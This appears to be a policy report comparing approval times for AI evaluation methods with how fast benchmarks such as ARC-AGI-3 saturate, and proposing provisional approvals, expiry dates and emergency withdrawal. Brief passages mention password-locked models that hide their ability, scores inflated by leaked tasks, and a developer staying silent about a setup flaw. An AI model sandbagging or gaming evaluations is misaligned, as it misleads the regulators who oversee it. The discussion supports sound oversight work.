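| Licensing body | Criteria for designating evaluators | Almost 16 months under California's SB 813 |
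| Standards body | An international standard | 18 to 36 months after members approve the project |
| Court | A disputed technical case, including the appeal | About five years for the EU's titanium dioxide classification |

Some of these figures are firmer than others. The accreditation time is a rule of thumb for ordinary laboratories, and accreditation for a test of dangerous AI capabilities could take longer. ISO gives its committees targets of 18, 24 or 36 months, but they can miss them. In the titanium dioxide case, companies sued in 2020 and the appeals ended in August 2025.

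The rows also measure different things. The institute's 30 days is the time to run a test that someone has already chosen. The 60 days that American agencies had to set up their classified cyber benchmark are a better guide to how quickly a government can adopt a method. The agencies met the deadline, but they didn't have to show outsiders any evidence that the benchmark works. The FDA asks for such evidence before it qualifies a drug development tool, and its review targets add up to 19 months.

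### JTC 21's missed deadlines

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In April 2025, Euronews reported that the standards would not be ready until 2026. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission might offer companies temporary guidance.

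In June 2025 the Commission updated its request. The Parliament's researchers give the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, since the standards bodies had already said they couldn't finish in 2025. Most of the standards weren't finished by either date.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group concerned with AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the subject, the size of JTC 21 (one of the largest European standards committees in memory), and the parts of the AI Act that have no counterpart in existing international standards. Smith also describes heated debates among the experts about working methods and who could take part, as the committee tried to work faster without producing unsound standards.

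In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN-CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including the small drafting group mentioned earlier. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October 2026, the only harmonised standard available was EN 18286, on quality management, which had taken 41 months from the Commission's request.

Legislators had meanwhile postponed the law's deadlines, citing missing standards as one reason. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in mid-2026, moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give Brussels more time. The criticism is partly that the Act demands too much, which more time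 won't fix.

For general-purpose models, the EU has done the opposite and started enforcing the law without a standard. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026. If it made the request in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the standard would appear in June 2030. Until then, developers can follow the Code of Practice, but doing so does not give them the presumption of conformity.

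So a slow certifier can either delay the law or leave the regulator to enforce it without an approved method. The second is probably worse for developers, who can't tell beforehand which tests the regulator will accept.

### How long a test lasts

ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how quickly a test can stop being useful. This reasoning benchmark consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the non-profit ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored 0.26%.

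By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 17 November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its score with the standard setup as 70.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had expected the test to last about a year.

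Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to perfect in just under eight months. Developing an international standard can take three years. If a committee had started work on a standard for ARC-AGI-3 the day it launched and taken three years, the standard would have appeared in March 2029, 28 months after the perfect score.

In general, if a test stays useful for *L* months and approval takes *A* months, regulators can use the approved test for *L* − *A* months, or not at all if *A* is larger:

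| Time to approve | Test that lasts 8 months | Test that lasts 2 years | Procedure that lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months of use | 23 months | 59 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 48 months |
| 36 months | None | None | 24 months |

The first column doesn't show how every AI test will fare. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning in simple games, not dangerous capabilities, and a competition with $2 million in prizes gave people a reason to beat it. A secret hacking test with longer tasks might last for years.

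A saturated test can also still be useful. By mid-November, at least five models from three companies had scored above 97% in ARC Prize's tests, so the adapted results could no longer rank them. But a regulator with a fixed threshold may not need a ranking. If models that score 60% on the invented hacking test can give attackers serious help, a model that scores 100% has crossed that threshold, provided the tasks haven't leaked.

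Low scores are a bigger worry than high ones as a test ages. Suppose attackers get better tools a year after the test was approved. A model that scored 70% with the old tools still needs safeguards, but one that scored 50% might now be dangerous too. A regulator should stop trusting the test to clear models before it stops trusting the test to flag them. If the tasks leak, high scores become the bigger worry, because a model that has seen the tasks can score well without having the skill.

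#### An outdated setup

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from a change in how people ran the test. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game's history. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. Ordinary customers could use both settings.

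The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's response, a rule that testers could use general-purpose settings available to all users but not software built for the benchmark. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both setups. It had updated its method in about five weeks without replacing any of the games.

OpenAI had a good reason to report this problem, because fixing it raised its score. If a high score on a hacking test meant extra safeguards, a developer would have the opposite incentive. It might learn within days that the approved setup was lowering its model's score and say nothing. The certifying body would have to look for such problems itself, or the law would have to require developers to report them.

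### How cryptographers acted in a day

Experts can judge a technical method in much less time than any decision in the table took. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that could resist quantum computers. The company's researchers had found the attack with an AI model. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day.

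The attack cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK-512, one version of the scheme, from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸ (The Hacker News, 2026). That is about four trillion times less, but still far too much for any computer. The designers withdrew the scheme because its safety margin had shrunk. Larger keys could have restored the margin but would have made HAWK less attractive.

A second case came in November, when Anthropic published four AI-generated papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind HAWK and several approved standards. One described a new quantum attack on lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month. It found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve and advised organisations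 to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The panel had probably seen the papers before publication, which would be sensible for AI evaluation too.

Several things made this speed possible. HAWK's designers had published an exact specification, so everyone was discussing the same scheme. Anthropic released code that let others check the attack, and a computer had checked the proofs in the lattice papers. Cryptographers also agree on how to measure a scheme's strength, by the work needed to break it, and the relevant experts were already reading and arguing about the candidates on NIST's public forum. HAWK was not yet in use, so its designers lost a candidate when it was withdrawn, but no one's products were left exposed.

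AI evaluation has few of these advantages. Its tasks are often secret, the models keep changing, and there is no agreed measure of how much error makes a test unfit. If one evaluator gets 52% and another gets 68% with better tools, the first test is wrong only if real attackers have those tools, and a computer can't check whether they do.

Still, some faults in AI tests would be almost as easy to demonstrate as a broken cipher. Someone could show that a scoring program counts failures as successes, or that the approved setup misses most of a password-locked model's ability. Others with the necessary access could confirm either fault within days. A certifying body could prepare by publishing a format for such reports and keeping reference models ready.

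Expertise and public evidence aren't enough if the body in charge doesn't want to act. NIST took six years to act on the weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, whereas HAWK's designers could withdraw their signature scheme themselves.

### The case for taking longer

HAWK is also an argument for slow approval. If NIST had made it a standard after two years of review, companies might have been using it in products when the attack appeared. Cryptographers withdrew HAWK in a day, but they spend years deciding what to approve. NIST asked for the first quantum-resistant candidates in 2016 and published the first resulting standards in 2024.

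Early acceptance of a bad test can keep it in use for decades, as it did with bite-mark analysis. Laboratories buy equipment and train staff to run the test, and developers plan their releases around it, so all of them then have a reason to defend it.

In March 2020, the FDA hastily let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without reviewing them first. Companies only had to validate the tests themselves and notify the agency. Well over a hundred tests came onto the market, and many were inaccurate. In May the FDA began requiring companies to submit their evidence. Two senior officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later acknowledged that the March policy was flawed.

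Some of the work also can't go faster without getting worse. The panel's imagined study with professional hackers takes several weeks. A study of only a few days might miss the attacks that take longest to develop, which could be the most serious.

But delay is safe only if there is a sensible rule for the period before a method is approved. A standards body can leave HAWK unapproved because people have other ways to sign documents. An AI developer, however, will release its model whether or not anyone has approved a test, and the regulator will have to use an unvalidated method or none.

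### Ways to keep an approval current

#### Provisional approval

Provisional approval would let a regulator use a promising method for limited purposes while full validation continues. After a few weeks of checks, a certifying body could confirm that every task in the hacking test is solvable, that graders agree, and that the evaluator gives the model suitable tools. The regulator could then use a high score as grounds for requiring closer monitoring or delaying a wider release, but not for imposing a fine. A developer could not use a low score as proof that its model was safe.

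Provisional approvals risk becoming permanent. The FDA has long approved some drugs on early evidence if companies agree to complete further trials, and some companies took years to do so. In 2022 Congress let the agency require that such trials be under way before approval. Provisional approval of an AI test should similarly depend on a validation study that has funding and a start date, and should lapse if the study stops.

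#### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to review a method, but the right date is hard to choose. A 12-month approval of ARC-AGI-3 would have stayed in force for four months after the test's first perfect score, while a three-month one would have expired before much had changed. Combining a date with events that trigger an earlier review would be better. For the hacking test, these might be a leaked task, a score above 90%, or a new setting that raises scores by more than the documented error.

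The law must also say what happens when a test's approval expires before a replacement is ready. If the duty to add safeguards lapsed with the test, a developer would gain by delaying the replacement. Existing safeguards should stay in place until a new test shows that the model doesn't need them, and the law could require temporary safeguards for new models in the meantime. Test makers should also start on replacements early. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, several months after models beat its predecessor.

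#### Approving the procedure for updates

Approving the procedure evaluators use to write, check and replace tasks, instead of a fixed list of tasks, does the most to extend the time a method can be used after approval. The procedure might last five years even if each set of tasks lasts eight months. If so, an approval that took three years would still leave two years of use.

Each new set would have to be about as hard as the old one, or the threshold would have to move. The regulator could calculate the new threshold with the statistical model from NIST's guidance. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the old tasks have a difficulty of 0. An AI model that solves 60% of them has an ability of log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If several AI models attempt both sets and their results show that the new tasks are 0.5 units harder, the first model's expected log-odds on the new set are 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09,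 or a success rate of about 48%. The regulator would have to lower the threshold from 60% to about 48% to keep the same standard. School examination boards make similar adjustments when they change the questions each year.

A team could do this in weeks, but only for tasks that measure the same skill. If attackers begin using swarms of AI agents, tests of a single agent may miss the new danger, even with a carefully adjusted threshold. Such a change should go back to the certifying body. The procedure also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the new tasks, so another team should check each set before evaluators use it.

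#### Flexible accreditation

A flexible scope would let an AI laboratory replace a task or increase the computing budget without waiting for approval each time. But accreditors may look at part of a laboratory's work only once every two years, which is long enough for three tests in a row if each lasted as long as ARC-AGI-3. Two laboratories could also update the same test differently, so that one reports 52% and the other 68%.

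Flexible scope would be safer if laboratories had to report each change to the accreditor and the regulator before using it, and to run both the old and new versions on at least one model. If the scores differed by more than an agreed amount, the laboratory would have to wait for a review.

#### Emergency withdrawal

A certifying body should be able to suspend a method within days when someone demonstrates a serious fault. It would first have another team reproduce the fault, then suspend the method, publish its reasons as far as secrecy allows, and complete a full review within a fixed period, such as 60 days.

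Developers would have an incentive to use this power against tests they dislike, so the remedy should depend on the kind of error a test makes. If the hacking test misses dangerous models, the regulator should stop using it to clear models but can keep using it to flag them. If it wrongly flags safe models, the regulator should pause new restrictions based on it.

Suspending a test also casts doubt on earlier results. In the invented case, a regulator that learned the approved tools were too weak would need a list of every model that had passed with them. It could then retest the ones closest to the threshold first, starting with the model that scored 52%.
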